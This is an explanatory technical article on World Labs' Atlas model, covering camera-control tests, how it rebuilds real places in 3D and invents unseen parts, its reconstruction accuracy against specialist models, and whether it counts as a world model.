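MiniMax H3 came closest to Atlas in World Labs' votes, and a version of it now accepts camera poses. In *SolarWM*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) adapted the model using a form of PRoPE, which builds camera positions into a transformer's attention. They trained it on video with known camera poses, drawn from a collection of 1.43 million clips. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the adapted model, SolarWM-H3, scored 79.9 for control, compared with 32.5 for the original using a text script.

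The jump suggests that much of Atlas's lead over MiniMax H3 could come from camera input and the training that goes with it. SolarWM-H3 also had extra training on camera movements, so the effect of the input alone is unclear. Several researchers worked on both SolarWM and the benchmark, on which SolarWM-H3 came first overall.

A model that accepts camera poses can still score below one guided by text. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano received the camera's movements as numbers and scored 35.7, less than Seedance 2.5 scored with text. Training can also improve text control. *H3-World* (2026) adapted MiniMax H3 to follow written commands tied to specific moments in the video, but it tested only short clips and relied mainly on selected examples to show that the method works in new situations.

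Control also weakens over time. In minute-long videos, Lu and colleagues found that five leading world models lost an average of 27 points between the first and last five seconds. SolarWM-H3 fell from 91.9 to 64.5. Atlas can generate videos of the same length, but World Labs has not said how long the clips shown to its raters were, so we can't tell from the votes whether Atlas avoids this decline.

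### Tests of Atlas since its release

Outside researchers have been able to test Atlas since 12 November, when World Labs opened it to the public with a developer interface. By early December, none appeared to have published a measurement of its camera accuracy. Zhou and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, and *Spatial Foundry* (2026), a paper on a dataset for spatial AI, discusses Atlas only as related work. The Chinese technology site ifanr tried the public version and described its tools for placing cameras and making videos, but did not compare the resulting camera movements with the requested ones (*李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城*, 2026). World Labs repeated the phrase "pixel-perfect camera control" when it introduced the real-time version, again without an error figure.

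A fairer test would use the same photograph and list of camera poses for Atlas, Stable Virtual Camera, AVM and SolarWM-H3. Researchers would recover the camera path from each video with the same software, then publish the rotation and position errors and a separate score for image quality. They could also supply two photographs taken a known distance apart, which would fix the scale and let them check distances as well as shapes. The paths should include orbits and returns to the starting point, and some should last a minute.

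ReCamMaster would be a better baseline for reframing existing footage, since it takes a video and generates it again along a new camera path. The researchers would still have to give each model the path in the units it uses. *Beyond Inpainting* had to convert the target path to centimetres for ReCamMaster, and using the wrong units could make an accurate model seem inaccurate.

Lu and colleagues also asked 20 raters, who were shown the requested camera path, to rank videos from six models across 90 cases. The raters' overall ranking closely matched the ranking from the automatic scores, with a rank correlation of at least 0.86 on every measure, including control.

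## How does Atlas rebuild a real place in 3D, and how much does it invent?

Atlas first estimates the distance to everything in the photographs. It uses those distances to place each pixel in 3D space, which produces a point cloud of the visible surfaces. Atlas can keep only these points, or it can generate views of the hidden parts and add them. The last step turns the points into Gaussian splats that other software can load.

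### From pixels to points

Atlas's sequences can include depth maps, so the network that generates video frames can also produce a depth map for each photograph. According to World Labs, Atlas takes a video of a real place, predicts the depth of every frame and combines the results.

Placing the pixels takes only simple geometry. Suppose the centre of the photograph is at pixel (u₀, v₀) and the focal length is f pixels. A pixel at (u, v) with depth Z lies at:

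X = (u − u₀) Z / f

Y = (v − v₀) Z / f

X is how far the point lies to the right of the camera's line of sight, Y is how far it lies below, and Z is its depth, or how far it lies straight ahead. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the pixel is 200 pixels to the right of the centre and the depth is 5 metres, then X is 200 × 5 / 1,000 = 1 metre. The line from the camera to the point is slightly longer than the depth, at 5.1 metres.

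If Atlas estimated 5.5 metres instead, it would place the point 1.1 metres to the right and half a metre too far ahead. The error would show only when the viewpoint moved, because the point would still lie on the same line of sight from the original camera.

These coordinates are relative to one camera, so merging several photographs takes another step. The software uses each camera's rotation R and position t to move its points into a shared set of coordinates:

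p = R (X, Y, Z) + t

Suppose the point in the example is the corner of a garden wall, level with the first camera. If that camera is the origin, the corner is at (1, 0, 5). A second camera at (4, 0, 5) faces left, straight at the corner, 3 metres away. With the correct depth, its pixel lands on the same spot, since 4 − 3 = 1. A depth estimate of 3.3 metres would put it at (0.7, 0, 5), and the merged cloud would show the corner twice, 30 centimetres apart. Atlas can avoid some of these mismatches because it estimates each depth map with the other photographs in its context.

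The formula also explains the gaps in a point cloud. On a wall that faces the camera, the points from neighbouring pixels are Z / f apart, which is 5 millimetres at a depth of 5 metres and 5 centimetres at 50 metres. The gaps are wider on a path that stretches away from the camera.

### Filling in what no camera saw

A Hacker News user asked whether Atlas would hallucinate what lies between the areas it reconstructs or could leave it hidden, like the "fog of war" over unexplored parts of a strategy game map. Justin Johnson answered that it can do either.

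In one mode, Atlas predicts a depth for each pixel of the input photographs and adds nothing else, so a photograph of a living room yields the front of the sofa with empty space behind it. Apple's SHARP, which makes a 3D scene from a single photograph, always works like this. The scene stops looking convincing once the viewer moves well outside the original view, according to Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026).

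In the other mode, Atlas fills in the missing parts of the scene so that they fit the rest. It generates new views and estimates their depth together, so a frame from behind the sofa has distances as well as colours. The same formula then places the frame's pixels in the room. World Labs' Viewfinder web app also generates colour and depth together for every frame a user adds.

Objects in the results aren't always fully three-dimensional. One Hacker News user who explored the online demos found that a drum set and a vending machine looked like flat layers that viewers couldn't walk around.

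Atlas then fills the remaining gaps between the points and turns the cloud into a splat scene that runs on the user's device. The launch post doesn't explain whether the network outputs the splats itself or a separate program fits them to the images, as in the original method by Kerbl and colleagues. If a program fits them, the generated views serve the same purpose as extra photographs in an ordinary capture. *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces* reports World Labs' claim that scenes from its earlier model, Marble, are more complete than depth maps or point clouds, which represent only surfaces.

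Even the mode that adds nothing involves some guesswork. A single photograph doesn't determine distance, so Atlas has to rely on what it learned in training, such as the usual height of a door. It could place a half-size door on a film set twice as far away as it really is. A second photograph from another position constrains the distance. If photographs from several positions show a wall, Atlas has evidence of both its colour and its position. If only one photograph shows the wall, Atlas has evidence of its colour but has to infer its distance. If none does, Atlas has to supply both.

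World Labs' published accuracy tests score only the points that correspond to pixels in the input photographs. They don't cover the invented parts.

### What more photographs change

In the launch post's example, Atlas invents less of a scene as it receives more photographs. World Labs first gave it one ground-level photograph of a garden and asked for an aerial view. Atlas reproduced the garden accurately and invented everything around it. When World Labs added a photograph of the cottage next to the garden, the new aerial view showed both correctly, but Atlas still invented the house to the left. World Labs then added a photograph of that main house, and describes the entire resulting scene as accurate.

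Each photograph replaced only one of the parts of the scene that Atlas had invented, so what the photographs show matters more than how many there are. Three photographs of the garden would have given Atlas more information about the flower beds but none about the house.

World Labs did the same on a larger scale with the Main Quad at Stanford University. It gave Atlas between two and twenty-five photographs, starting at the grassy entrance and moving toward the mosaics on the front of Memorial Church. All the photographs were taken from the ground, but the resulting camera paths go far above the campus.

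An aerial view depends heavily on roofs, which ground-level photographs show poorly. If a roof slopes at 20 degrees and its eaves are 8 metres up, someone holding a phone at a height of 1.5 metres can see the near slope only from more than about 18 metres away, and can't see the far slope at all. Atlas can continue the tiles it sees across the rest of the roof, and it will often be right, but it would probably miss a skylight or a row of solar panels on the far side. World Labs doesn't mention comparing either example with a real aerial photograph.

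World Labs says of Atlas that "the more it sees, the less it imagines". According to the company, Atlas can typically reconstruct a place faithfully from as few as two or three images, and it can use over a hundred in one context. Viewfinder accepts up to 64 images, according to ifanr. The claim about two or three images is plausible for a place that so few pictures can mostly cover, such as a small garden, but it can't hold for a ten-room building, because most of the rooms wouldn't appear in any picture.

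One Hacker News user guessed that a dozen or so phone pictures would be enough for a whole house, which is about two per room in a house with six rooms. Two pictures from opposite corners might show most of the walls, but not the backs of cupboards or the floor under a bed. Some pictures would also have to be taken through doorways, because Atlas needs overlapping views to position the rooms relative to each other.

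World Labs also says the scene stays consistent however often the user changes the camera path. That's useful for film-making, but a consistent reconstruction can still be wrong. If Atlas invents a blue door at the back of the cottage and keeps that frame in its context, every later path can show the same door, and converting the scene to splats makes it a permanent part of the 3D scene.

### Ordinary 3D capture

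Photogrammetry is the traditional way to build a 3D model from photographs. The software finds the same feature in several overlapping pictures and calculates its position from its direction from each camera. Splat capture usually begins with the same calculation. For example, fVDB Reality Capture's *Reconstructing a Gaussian Splat Radiance Field and High Quality Mesh*, a tutorial for NVIDIA software, starts with drone photographs, their camera poses and a sparse set of points, and produces a splat scene and then a triangle mesh.

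Starling Lab, a joint project of Stanford and the University of Southern California on data integrity, says that splat scenes draw on dozens or hundreds of photographs or video frames. Atlas can start with far fewer:

| | Photogrammetry | Splat capture | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Often dozens or hundreds | Dozens or hundreds | One to over a hundred |
| Equipment | Phone, camera or drone, plus measured markers for survey work | Phone, camera or drone | Phone or camera |
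| Where no camera looked | A hole or a smooth patch | A hole or blurry splats | Empty space or generated scenery, depending on the mode |

Atlas's main practical advantage over ordinary photogrammetry is that it needs fewer photographs, taken with less care. World Labs stresses that Atlas needs no special capture equipment, but photogrammetry often doesn't either. To scan a room for photogrammetry, someone has to walk around it slowly, overlap each picture with the last and photograph every object from several sides. Even then, the software may fail to match points between pictures of a blank wall or a shiny surface. Atlas can estimate the depth there from what it has learned about walls and windows.

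Atlas's advantage shrinks with more photographs. If a hundred sharp ones cover every surface, ordinary software can calculate most positions directly, leaving little for Atlas to fill in.

A hole in an ordinary scan shows the operator where to take another picture. Photogrammetry programs can close holes when they build a mesh, but the patch is usually smooth and easy to recognise. Atlas may fill the same hole with an invented bookcase that matches the rest of the room, so the operator sees no reason to take another picture.

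### Where invention helps and where it does harm

World Labs lists fleshing out a concept for a game level among the uses of Atlas. Atlas can invent the back wall of a fantasy castle without getting it wrong, because no real wall exists. But game developers need solid geometry, and one Hacker News user called Atlas "completely useless" for blocking out game maps because splats give a player nothing to collide with. World Labs now offers a tool that converts splats to meshes, and ifanr reports that the output includes surface textures and can go straight into a game engine. A developer still has to check the mesh, since a floating splat in a doorway could become an invisible obstacle.

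Film crews can use Atlas for previsualisation, which means planning shots with a rough version of the scene before filming. Foroudian (2026), in *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation*, names this as one of Atlas's main uses. If the crew will build the set physically or digitally, it can copy whatever Atlas invented.

Using Atlas to scout a real location is riskier. Suppose a director has two photographs of a farmhouse, and Atlas puts an open field behind it where there is really a row of trees. The director plans a long crane shot over the field and discovers the trees on the day of filming. One more photograph, showing the area behind the farmhouse, would have prevented this, but only if someone had known that Atlas invented that part of the scene.

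Foroudian also lists design visualisation among the uses of Atlas. An architect's client can judge from a generated living room whether the plan feels cramped, but a carpenter fitting a cabinet between two walls needs the exact distance between them. The developer of a computer-aided design app wrote on Hacker News that world models reconstruct spaces well but produce poor editable geometry. The app's users want surfaces they can assign dimensions to, which a mesh doesn't provide.

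Other users of the site asked about accuracy the day after the launch. One asked whether Atlas could replace photogrammetry when accuracy is needed. Another wanted to enter the sizes of walls (8 by 5 feet) and paintings, and have Atlas match those dimensions exactly. Neither had received an answer by that evening.

Exact sizes are hard to recover because photographs alone don't determine the scale of a scene. If every depth and every distance between cameras is 10% too large, a 4-metre wall becomes 4.4 metres long, with no visible sign of the error. Surveyors avoid this by including something whose size or position they have measured. Someone using Atlas could also measure an object in the real place and rescale the scene to match, but this would correct only the overall scale. It wouldn't fix distortions such as a bent wall, or give the true dimensions of anything Atlas invented.

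World Labs also suggests using Atlas to inspect progress on a construction site. This could work for the parts that appear in the photographs. But if a contractor photographs only three sides of an unfinished building, Atlas might complete the fourth with brickwork and windows, because most buildings in its training data have them. The inspector would then see work that nobody has done. Even on the photographed sides, Atlas can smooth away a crack a few pixels wide when it redraws the wall from a new angle. An inspector should therefore use the mode that adds nothing and keep the original photographs next to the 3D scene.

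Courts also need to know which parts of a reconstruction were recorded and which were invented. One Hacker News user feared that the police would use Atlas to fabricate crime-scene videos convincing enough to sway a jury. Another replied that the defence should show the jury the same video with the lead prosecutor as the culprit. That would show that the people in a video can be faked, but the room itself may be harder to challenge. For example, an invented hallway wall could decide a case that depends on whether a witness could see the door from the stairs.

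### Does Atlas mark what it invented?

World Labs doesn't mention marking invented regions in its launch post or in its November post on the real-time version. A standard splat file stores each splat's position, size, rotation, colour and opacity, but not whether a photograph showed that spot. Viewfinder exports splats as PLY or SPZ files, and World Labs could add that information to the PLY files as an extra field.

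In February 2026, before Atlas existed, Starling Lab described how much difference a label could make. Its writer loaded Dorothea Lange's 1930s photograph of migrant workers into Google's Genie 3 and walked around inside it. The scene behind the camera matched the period, and nothing in the output distinguished it from the part Lange had photographed. Starling Lab found that Genie 3 and other world models, including Marble, attached no record of where their content came from.

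One standard for such records is C2PA, which attaches a signed history to a file. A C2PA record could show that AI helped make a scene, but a single label for the whole file wouldn't show that the cottage is real and the house next to it is invented.

Users who keep the photographs, poses and depth maps can work much of this out for themselves by running the projection backwards. A splat at (X, Y, Z) relative to a camera should appear in that camera's photograph at:

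u = u₀ + f X / Z

v = v₀ + f Y / Z

If this position is outside the frame, or Z is negative because the splat is behind the camera, the photograph doesn't show the splat. Otherwise, the program compares Z with the depth map. For example, if a splat on the back wall of a living room is 4 metres away but the depth map gives 3 metres at that pixel, a sofa may have blocked the camera's view of that part of the wall. A splat that fails the test for every photograph must come from the model, and the program can colour it red or delete it. The test is less reliable at the edges of objects, where a small error in depth can make a hidden surface seem visible.

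Another check is to generate the hidden part several times, each time from different random noise and without the earlier attempts in the context. If the back of the house has two windows in one version and four in the next, the photographs don't determine how many there are. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence that the photographs do determine a detail, since Atlas might draw the same chimney every time only because most houses of that kind have one.

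## How accurate is its 3D reconstruction?

In World Labs' own test, the points Atlas placed in 3D were off by an average of about 2.5% of their distance, or 25 centimetres at 10 metres. Five models built specially for reconstruction had larger average errors. The test supplied the camera poses, which software normally has to estimate first.

### Measuring the error

In each trial, a model receives a set of photographs with their camera poses and predicts one 3D point for every pixel. The output for each photograph is a point map, a grid of the same shape that stores a position (X, Y, Z) instead of a colour at each pixel. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure these positions from a single reference camera in *VGGT-Ω*, the paper on one of the rival models, so all the point maps share one set of coordinates. The task matches the Atlas mode that does not add hidden parts of the scene.

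World Labs scores the point maps by absolute relative error, or AbsRel. Its post gives no formula, but the usual one for N points is:

AbsRel = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖ / ‖pᵢ‖

Here pᵢ is a point's true position, p̂ᵢ is its predicted position, and ‖pᵢ‖ is its true distance from the origin, which is usually the reference camera. If the corner of a wall is at (1, 0, 5), it is 5.1 metres from the camera. A model that puts it at (1.1, 0, 5.5) is off by 51 centimetres, so the relative error is 0.51 / 5.1, or 10%. The same percentage means a larger error for more distant points, so an error of 2.5% is 5 centimetres at 2 metres and 1 metre at 40 metres.

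AbsRel compares each pixel's point with the true point for that same pixel. Another common measure, Chamfer distance, compares each point with the nearest true point. If a model places a whole tabletop 20 centimetres too far to the left, most of its points still lie close to some part of the real tabletop, so the Chamfer distance stays small, while AbsRel counts the full 20 centimetres. Wang and colleagues also chose a pixel-by-pixel measure for their experiments, because large surfaces such as walls and floors can dominate the Chamfer distance.

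World Labs published only the average error, which can hide a few very large errors. If every point is off by 2.5%, a wall might look slightly bent or sit slightly too far back. If 99 points in 100 are off by 1% and the last is off by 150%, the average is also about 2.5%, but the wall is nearly perfect and stray points hang in the room. To tell these cases apart, researchers often also report the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

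### The specialist models

The baselines include Pi3X, VGGT-Ω, Depth Anything 3 and MapAnything. All four are feed-forward models, which compute the geometry directly by running the photographs through a neural network once. Photogrammetry software instead repeatedly adjusts its estimates of the cameras and 3D points until they agree.

Much of the design comes from VGGT, a 2025 model. Its transformer alternates between attention that relates patches within each photograph and attention that relates patches across all the photographs. The second kind lets the network match the same table leg in two views. According to *Visual Geometry Transformer in the Wild* (2026), VGGT produces camera parameters, a depth map, a point map, a confidence map and features for tracking points between views for each photograph.

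Attention across all the photographs takes a lot of computation. A 512 by 512 photograph divided into patches 16 pixels wide has 1,024 patches, so ten photographs have 10,240, and comparing each patch with every other takes about 105 million comparisons. VGGT-Ω, the successor to VGGT, replaces a quarter of these attention layers with layers that need less computation. Each photograph gets a few extra tokens, called registers, that summarise it, and in the replacement layers only the registers exchange information between photographs. With 20 registers per photograph, for example, ten photographs would need 40,000 comparisons.

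The change raised the average point error only slightly, from 0.071 to 0.073, in a test by Wang and colleagues. The change and other simplifications cut the memory needed for training to about 30% of VGGT's, which let the researchers train on 15 times as much labelled data as earlier work. More data greatly reduced the point error, which fell from 0.275 to 0.073 as they increased the number of training sequences in tenfold steps.

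Pi3X extends Pi3, an earlier model that fixed a weakness in VGGT. VGGT measures everything relative to one reference photograph, so the order of the photographs can affect the result. In Pi3, reordering the photographs changes only the order of the outputs. Pi3X can also take camera poses as input, and World Labs provided them when testing it.

Depth Anything 3 predicts a depth and a ray for every pixel. The ray gives the camera's position and the pixel's direction in shared coordinates, so the program locates each point by following the ray from the camera to the predicted depth. MapAnything, by Keetha, Müller and colleagues (2025), accepts photographs alone or with lens calibration, camera poses or depth measurements. It predicts geometry in real units such as metres.

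### Results on seven datasets

World Labs ran all the baselines itself so that every model followed the same procedure. The table gives AbsRel in thousandths, so 25.3 means 2.53%.

| Dataset | What it contains | Atlas | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | Small objects | 8.6 | 9.7 (VGGT-Ω) |
| ETH3D | Rooms, buildings and outdoor areas | 9.3 | 11.4 (VGGT-Ω) |
| KITTI | Streets filmed from a car | 60.0 | 60.2 (Pi3X) |
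| NRGBD | Computer-generated rooms | 6.5 | 10.5 (VGGT-Ω) |
| 7-Scenes | Real rooms | 37.8 | 39.3 (Pi3X) |
| Tanks and Temples | Large objects and buildings | 42.4 | 40.2 (VGGT-Ω) |
| ScanNet | Real rooms | 12.4 | 15.7 (Pi3X) |
| Average | | 25.3 | 28.7 (Pi3X) |

Atlas had the lowest error on six of the seven datasets, but its lead varied widely. On NRGBD its error was 38% below that of the best baseline, while on KITTI the difference was 0.3%, effectively a tie. On the seventh dataset, Tanks and Temples, VGGT-Ω beat Atlas by about 5% and Pi3X matched Atlas exactly.

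At Atlas's error rates on the indoor datasets, its estimate for a surface 3 metres away would be off by about 2 centimetres on NRGBD, 4 on ScanNet and 11 on 7-Scenes. At its KITTI rate, its estimate for a parked car 20 metres away would be off by 1.2 metres. Every model did badly on 7-Scenes, as did the models Wang and colleagues tested on it, so some of that error may come from the depth sensor that supplied the "true" distances.

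The overall average gives most weight to the datasets with the largest errors. KITTI alone contributes a third of Atlas's total. Leaving it out changes the order of the baselines:

| Model | Average of all seven | Average without KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 25.3 | 19.5 |
| Pi3X | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| VGGT-Ω | 36.4 | 25.6 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 39.3 | 30.3 |
| MapAnything | 47.7 | 36.4 |

The remaining baseline averaged 34.7 with KITTI and 28.0 without it, so VGGT-Ω overtakes it when KITTI's street scenes are excluded. VGGT-Ω did poorly on two datasets, scoring 101.4 on KITTI and 36.6 on ScanNet, which together account for 84% of its deficit to Atlas. On the other five, Atlas averaged 20.9 and VGGT-Ω averaged 23.4, ahead of Pi3X at 25.0.

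The plain average also understates Atlas's lead over Pi3X. Atlas had about half the error of Pi3X on ETH3D (9.3 against 18.7) and NRGBD (6.5 against 13.3), but these errors are so small that halving them hardly changes the average. Atlas's error is 12% lower than Pi3X's by the plain average and 24% lower by the geometric mean, which gives halving a small error the same weight as halving a large one.

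Picking the best baseline for each place would give an average of 26.7, only slightly worse than Atlas. In practice, nobody knows in advance which baseline will be best, and a single model that does well on small objects, rooms and streets is more convenient. Atlas's result is impressive for a model that also generates video.

World Labs describes the photographs as sparse but doesn't say how many it used per trial or how many scenes it tested. Readers therefore can't tell from the chart how much accuracy Atlas loses when a user supplies three photographs instead of twenty, or whether the smaller leads, such as 37.8 against 39.3 on 7-Scenes, would hold for a different set of scenes.

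### What the camera poses are worth

The released version of VGGT-Ω takes only images and estimates the cameras itself. Wang and colleagues found that adding camera poses and other extra inputs during the main training often made the model worse, although early experiments with adding them in later fine-tuning went well. World Labs says that every model in its test receives the poses, but it doesn't explain how it supplied them to VGGT-Ω, which has no input for them. It could have let VGGT-Ω estimate its own cameras and then aligned the result with the true coordinates, or used only the model's depth maps and placed the pixels with the known poses.

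The choice matters because a small camera error moves every point in the photograph. If a camera's estimated direction is off by one degree, a point straight ahead moves sideways by about 1.7% of its distance from that camera. This shift of 17 thousandths is larger than Atlas's total error on DTU, ETH3D, NRGBD or ScanNet.

Specialist models still make errors of this size. Wang and colleagues scored camera estimates for pairs of photographs. A perfect relative pose scores 100, and the score falls as the error grows, reaching 0 at 3 degrees. With ten random frames from each ETH3D scene, Depth Anything 3 averaged 46.1, the score it would get if every pair were off by about 1.6 degrees. Sometimes its errors were much more visible. When a drone's camera rolled as it flew toward a tower, the model reconstructed the tower several times because it had misjudged where the camera was. Giving the model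 the correct camera poses could prevent much of this duplication.

The comparison with Pi3X is therefore the cleanest in the chart, because both models could use the poses. Atlas beat Pi3X on five datasets, though some of the wins were narrow. The two tied on Tanks and Temples and were almost level on KITTI. Atlas's margin over VGGT-Ω is harder to interpret, because part of it may be due to VGGT-Ω's lack of pose input.

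The other baseline scores look plausible next to published ones. Wang and colleagues measured MapAnything's depth error at 22 thousandths on NRGBD and 35 on ETH3D, and World Labs measured point errors of 20.2 and 34.8. VGGT-Ω's errors were 11 and 12 in Wang's test and 10.5 and 11.4 in World Labs' test. Depth Anything 3 is an exception, since its error on ETH3D was 15 in Wang's test but 23.8 in World Labs' test. The two tests used different measures and probably different frames, so their results needn't agree exactly, but the results give little reason to suspect that World Labs ran the rival models incorrectly.

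### The problem with VGGT-Ω's results

In August 2026, VGGT-Ω's developers warned that contamination, meaning test material in the training data, might have inflated the results of the one-billion-parameter model they had released. A model trained on a room and its correct distances can partly recall those distances, so its score overstates how well it would do in an unfamiliar room.

The developers responded by retraining the model. According to the project's repository, Facebook Research's *vggt-omega* (2026), they released the new version and its training code on 8 September, partly to address "a potential concern with the original checkpoint", or saved copy of the trained model. They still recommend the original for ordinary use, but want future benchmark comparisons to use the retrained version. The October version of the paper also refers readers to the repository for updated results.

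World Labs published its chart on 1 September, a week before the retrained model came out, so it probably tested the original, which was the main version available at the time.

If contamination lowered VGGT-Ω's errors, Atlas's true lead is larger than the reported one. This could matter most on Tanks and Temples, the one dataset where VGGT-Ω won. But the main tables in the VGGT-Ω paper don't include that dataset, so a problem with the paper's benchmarks wouldn't necessarily extend to it. Running the retrained model through World Labs' test would give a more reliable comparison, but it wouldn't measure the effect of contamination exactly, because the retrained model also works at a lower image resolution (416 instead of 512).

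A stronger version of VGGT-Ω could also close the gap. Wang and colleagues trained one with ten billion parameters, which Facebook Research does not list for download. In their paper, its depth error was lower than the one-billion-parameter version's on 7-Scenes (0.050 versus 0.060), NRGBD (0.007 versus 0.011) and ETH3D (0.009 versus 0.012). If VGGT-Ω's errors in World Labs' test fell in the same proportions, they would be about 37.7, 6.7 and 8.6, compared with 37.8, 6.5 and 9.3 for Atlas. This projection relies on rounded numbers that contamination may have affected, but it suggests Atlas would be roughly level with the best specialist on these datasets.

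If Atlas itself was trained on the test scenes, its lead would look too large. World Labs says it trained Atlas on "a large diverse corpus of multimodal data" but doesn't say whether it removed those scenes. All seven test datasets are public, and researchers have used them for years, so overlap is a real possibility. Outsiders can check more of VGGT-Ω's training data. Its paper names about 30 public datasets used in training, including ScanNet, and on 10 September Facebook Research released lists of the exact sequences used from eight datasets.

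VGGT-Ω had nearly three times Atlas's error on ScanNet, even though it was trained on that dataset. Noise in ScanNet's depth measurements, which show uneven walls and floors, can't explain the gap, because World Labs scored Atlas and Pi3X on the same dataset and both did far better. VGGT-Ω's lack of pose input is a more likely cause, though only a test with and without poses could confirm it.

### Errors the benchmark can't detect

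The benchmark excludes errors in estimating camera poses, which are the first source of error for a user with phone photographs. World Labs hasn't published pose errors for Atlas, or reconstruction errors for photographs without known poses. The error for casual captures is therefore probably higher than the 2.5% average, especially when the photographs overlap little.

Some visible parts of a photograph, such as sky, also have no true distance to compare with. Wang and colleagues found that VGGT-Ω sometimes attached sky pixels to objects in the foreground, so a roof could end up with a fringe of blue points. They trained an extra part of the network to recognise such regions, and it did so accurately, but the sky pixels stayed in the wrong place. A benchmark that skips pixels without a measured distance wouldn't count this mistake, and World Labs' test can't show whether Atlas makes it.

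A low average error doesn't guarantee a good-looking surface either. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler final stage for their network that often scored better than the alternatives but left visible blocks in the depth maps, so they kept some extra layers to smooth out the blocks. If a flat wall were reconstructed as a grid of steps only a few millimetres high, AbsRel would barely change, but the steps would show when light fell across the wall.

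The benchmark evaluates only point maps, so it also can't measure any blur or floating blobs introduced when Atlas turns the points into splats. It doesn't test the parts of a scene that no input photograph shows, either. Researchers could measure both by holding back some photographs of a real place, rendering the splats from the same camera poses, and comparing the results. World Labs gives no such score in its launch post, though it calls Atlas a major step toward solving novel view synthesis from a few images.

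All the named rivals are feed-forward models, so the chart doesn't show whether Atlas could replace photogrammetry for accurate work, as one Hacker News user asked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that traditional software still has an advantage when the photographs are good. It can estimate camera angles to within a few hundredths of a degree, and an error of 0.03 degrees moves a point 10 metres away by about 5 millimetres. Feed-forward models are much faster and can handle photographs taken from almost the same position, where the traditional calculation fails. They can also provide a starting point for traditional software to refine. Atlas's depth maps could perhaps be used this way, but World Labs hasn't shown this.

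By early December, no outside group appeared to have published a reconstruction benchmark that includes Atlas. Someone could run a useful first test without a laboratory by photographing a newly furnished room, reconstructing it with Atlas and its rivals, and comparing distances in the reconstructions with laser scanner measurements. Because the room would be newly furnished, none of the models could have been trained on images of it.

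## Is Atlas a model of the physical world or a video generator?

Atlas keeps track of the shape and appearance of a place, which many video generators do poorly. There is much less evidence that it can predict how things move, and World Labs has published no test of whether it can predict what happens when someone pushes them. The company claimed more in its launch post, where it called Atlas a world simulator and said it understands both spatial structure and how the world evolves over time. When the real-time version came out two months later, World Labs more modestly described models like Atlas as "generative renderers".

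People use the term "world model" too loosely for it to settle whether Atlas models the physical world. Experts told Tech Brew (2025) that the term was vague and at risk of becoming hype. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in Huxiu's *世界模型* (2026) that it has come to stand for everything today's AI systems lack. Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?* gives a more useful definition, a mathematical model that predicts how a world will change in response to actions or new conditions. Atlas meets that definition if the only action is moving the camera, but nobody outside World Labs has shown that it does for actions such as knocking a glass off a table.

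### Renderers, simulators and planners

World Labs proposed its own definitions in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), three months before it launched Atlas. The taxonomy starts from a diagram used in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. In the diagram, an agent, such as a robot, takes an action that changes the state of the world. The state is a complete description of every object, including its position and velocity. The agent never sees the state directly, so it uses observations, such as camera images, to choose its next action.

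The formal name for this loop is a partially observable Markov decision process. If s is the state, a the action and o the observation, two probabilities describe the world at time t:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

p(oₜ | sₜ)

The first is the probability of the next state, given the current state and the action. The second is the probability of an observation, given the state.

Suppose a mug stands 10 centimetres from the edge of a table and a robot pushes it 15 centimetres toward that edge. In World Labs' terms, a renderer outputs observations, in this case pictures of the mug falling. A simulator outputs the state, including where the mug is and how fast it is moving. A planner outputs actions, which might include a shorter push if the goal is to keep the mug in one piece.

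World Labs classed both Genie 3 and its own RTFM as renderers because they don't explicitly represent 3D structure. The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through the city. World Labs also warned against relying on renderers' output to design a building or train a robot, because renderers are designed to produce visually plausible output.

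After the launch, World Labs staff placed Atlas somewhere between a renderer and a simulator. It generates views of a consistent 3D world, as a renderer does, and it can output explicit 3D to help with simulation. They said it doesn't currently predict actions for a robot, so it isn't a planner, though it could help train one.

Whether Atlas is halfway to a simulator depends on which of World Labs' definitions applies. In June, the company counted any "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful" representation as a simulator's output. An accurate 3D model of an empty room would qualify, even though nothing in it moves. After the launch, staff explained that simulators predict how the world responds to actions, which is a much stricter requirement. Atlas's depth maps and point clouds meet the June definition but not the stricter one.

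They also contain only a small part of the state. A point cloud of the kitchen records where the surface of the mug is, but not that the mug weighs 300 grams, is full of coffee or is already sliding toward the edge.

### Reframing video from a few phones

World Labs' main demonstration involving time is the "bullet time" effect, in which the action freezes while the viewpoint moves around it. World Labs has described the equipment and the results but not every step in between. The missing steps mostly follow from what Atlas needs as input.

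To film a skateboarder's jump, for example, a crew first places three to five phones or action cameras around the ramp. World Labs' engineers and researchers used ordinary phones on tripods and clamps that fit in a backpack. The cameras' views have to overlap so software can work out each camera's pose (its position and orientation). Because the tripods stay still, each pose holds for the whole clip.

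The crew then has to synchronise the clips, for example by matching a clap that all the phones recorded. The match won't be perfect, because at 30 frames a second the nearest frames from two phones can be up to a sixtieth of a second apart. A skateboarder moving at 5 metres a second travels 8 centimetres in that time.

That is enough to throw off the distance calculation. If two phones stand 2 metres apart and point the same way, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the horizontal position of a skateboarder 5 metres away differs by 400 pixels between the two pictures. Eight centimetres of sideways movement changes this difference by about 17 pixels, so the usual formula for distance would put the skateboarder at 4.8 or 5.2 metres. Atlas may handle the mismatch better than the formula, since it has learned what people on skateboards look like, but World Labs hasn't published a test.

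Next, the editor chooses the moment to freeze and takes one frame from each clip. These three to five pictures and their poses form the spatial context, just as photographs of a kitchen would. The editor draws a camera path around the skateboarder, and Atlas generates the frames along it. Five phones spread evenly over a 120-degree arc are 30 degrees apart, while three are 60 degrees apart, and Atlas has to fill in the views between them. If all the phones are in front of the ramp, Atlas also has to invent the back of the skateboarder's jacket.

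To restart the action, the editor can end the path at the pose of one of the real phones and cut to that phone's footage, which shows the skateboarder's actual landing.

The freeze effect could save film-makers a lot of money, but it is little help in judging whether Atlas can model motion. The movement before and after the freeze comes from the phone footage. During the freeze, the skateboarder hangs in mid-air while Atlas supplies the camera movement, which it could do even if it had not learned that a person in mid-air will fall.

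### Motion while the camera moves

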